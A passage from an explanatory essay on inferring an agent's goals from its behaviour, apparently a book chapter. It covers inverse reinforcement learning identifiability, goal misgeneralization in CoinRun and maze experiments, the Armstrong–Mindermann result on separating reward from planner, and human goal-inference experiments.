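A change in the discount factor can help in the same way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that if an agent's behaviour is noisy in a known way, its behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is typically enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant.

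Potential shaping shows why this works. Additions of 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel out for a gardener with γ = 0.9, but not for one with a different γ. With potentials of 10 and 9, a noisy gardener with γ = 0.9 waits on 39% of moist days under both the original reward for moist soil and the shaped version. At γ = 0.5, she waits on 44% of moist days under the original reward and 39% under the shaped one, so the observer can tell the two rewards apart.

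To use this method, an observer must see the same purpose pursued under two discount factors. That might happen if the gardener's lease became less secure, which would raise her chance of losing the garden at each step. The observer must also know or work out both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports an experiment in which several simulated experts shared a reward function but had different, unknown discount factors. Only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour of the full set of experts, but with just two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors fitted, each with its own reward function. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

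*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier research aimed only to copy good behaviour in environments the observer had already seen. Experimental ambiguity does no harm there, but it matters when someone wants to know what the agent would do in a new task.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a trained program ran past the coin, which can happen when nobody varies the environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the program a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin lay next to the end wall throughout training, so getting the coin, getting to the wall and moving right as far as possible required the same moves.

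The program was indifferent to a coin placed elsewhere, which counted against the coin as its goal but left two other candidates: reaching the end wall and moving right. To test which fitted better, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right through it every time, so moving right best fitted its behaviour.

Another part of the program estimates future reward, which helps with training but does not choose the moves. Its estimates were highest when the program was touching the wall and had not yet passed through, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An observer could therefore have concluded from these estimates that the program's purpose was to reach the wall, even though its moves suggested that the purpose was to go right.

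Langosco and colleagues connect these failures to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. In another test, they trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which did not determine whether colour or shape was the goal. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the program missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train a program that collected coins anywhere. But in a maze where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where the cheese could appear before the program stopped relying on its location.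 There seems to be no general rule for how much the target's position must vary in training.

A success rate can also be a misleading guide to purpose. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a program on *CoinRun* in the original way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13% of the coins, but a simple program that only moved right, with or without jumping, collected 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained program did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also observed it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

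They also tried to recover the intended goal without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their method compared images from the training levels with images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person could then look at a typical image for each and choose between them, which supplied the information that the training levels lacked. A program trained on the chosen reward function collected 71.70% of the coins, while one that pursued the average of the two, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. The method belongs to a company and the paper tests it on only one game, so this is limited evidence that it works elsewhere.

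### When the agent makes mistakes

The methods so far assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from a reward function to its behaviour, either because the agent plans perfectly or because its mistakes follow a known pattern. But nobody fully knows the patterns in people's mistakes. A gardener who meant to leave her peas until day 12 but picks them on day 10 may want early peas, or she may want the larger crop and have given in to temptation.

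Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate the reward function from the *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both. They prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. For "always water", the possible explanations include:

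| What the gardener wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Moist soil | Chooses the best policy |
| Dry soil | Chooses the worst policy |
| Nothing | Waters whatever she wants |
| To water | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to water | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the gardener in more environments doesn't help, because someone who wants dry soil and always chooses the worst policy for getting it will act in every garden exactly like someone who wants moist soil and plans perfectly. Moving the coin could separate two goals only because the researchers assumed the program was competent.

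Even a cautious helper cannot be sure of avoiding a large shortfall. Suppose a neighbour wants to look after the garden as the gardener would wish, but assumes nothing about how the gardener plans. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about how far a policy's value falls short of the best attainable value. Whatever the neighbour does, the shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the gardener's behaviour.

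Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot rule out these explanations, absurd as they may seem, by choosing the simplest one. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so even the simplest explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. "She wants nothing and waters anyway" is hardly longer than that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning "wants moist soil, chooses the best" into "wants dry soil, chooses the worst" only requires reversing two signs, so those two explanations are about equally simple.

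The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Somebody could devise a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but choosing that language would mean assuming the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to include how strong this effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, but even without it, an observer cannot use simplicity to decide between a wish for moist soil and a wish for dry soil.

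How worrying this is depends partly on what a purpose is. On the interpretive view, no gardener could want dry soil and always do the opposite of what would produce it. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it does not decide between the explanations of the gardener with the peas, who is roughly rational whichever is right. On the causal view, evidence about how she reaches her decisions could help. The theorem does not cover such evidence, because it assumes an observer who knows only the policy and the environment. Asking her would be of limited help, because her answer is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

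### How people infer goals

In practice, people regularly attribute goals to one another and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hold that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether one such set of assumptions accounts for people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The researchers told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot arrived, and the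 participants rated how likely each goal was.

The researchers compared the ratings with a model in which every move has a cost until the dot reaches its goal. The dot usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes makes mistakes, and Bayes' rule turns its moves into a probability for each goal. There were three versions of the model, plus a simple rule that looked only at the dot's latest move. In a further experiment, with 95 animations, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had had in mind at an earlier point. The correlations with people's average ratings were:

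| Assumption about the dot | Judging as it moves | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may visit another place on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule comes close to the best model because their predictions are similar for most of the animations. They differ when the dot has gone around the wall even though the wall had a gap. The dot's latest moves may then fit A and B equally well, but going through the gap would have been a shorter way to B. In such cases participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the model with changing goals predicted, while the simple rule predicted about equal ratings. People seem to consider what an efficient agent would have done earlier, as well as where the dot is going now.

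These correlations measure how well a model matches people's judgements, not how often the judgements are right. The participants also knew that the dot was pursuing one of three possible goals, so they never had to consider that it might be trying to avoid A and doing it badly. The experiment supports the claim that people share assumptions about planning, but it can't show that those assumptions are correct.

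The problem with the peas also arises here on a small scale, because a detour may be a mistake on the way to a fixed goal or an efficient route to a goal that has since changed. The model with a fixed goal fit people's ratings only if the dots were assumed to be very clumsy, whereas the model with changing goals could fit them with more competent dots. When participants judged afterwards, the best fit had clumsier dots and a 0.65 chance of a change of goal after each move, up from 0.25. Baker and colleagues suggest that the clumsiness may be partly due to the instructions, which this time said that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go" and so may have changed what people assumed about planning.

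Some of these assumptions appear in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal, even after the obstacles had changed. Liu and Spelke (2016) say researchers have long proposed that a key principle people use to understand one another is that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs, but that the origins of this principle remain an open question.

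Other assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Two auditors from different backgrounds might therefore agree on every entry in a physician's log and still disagree about whether a needless referral resulted from greed or an honest mistake.
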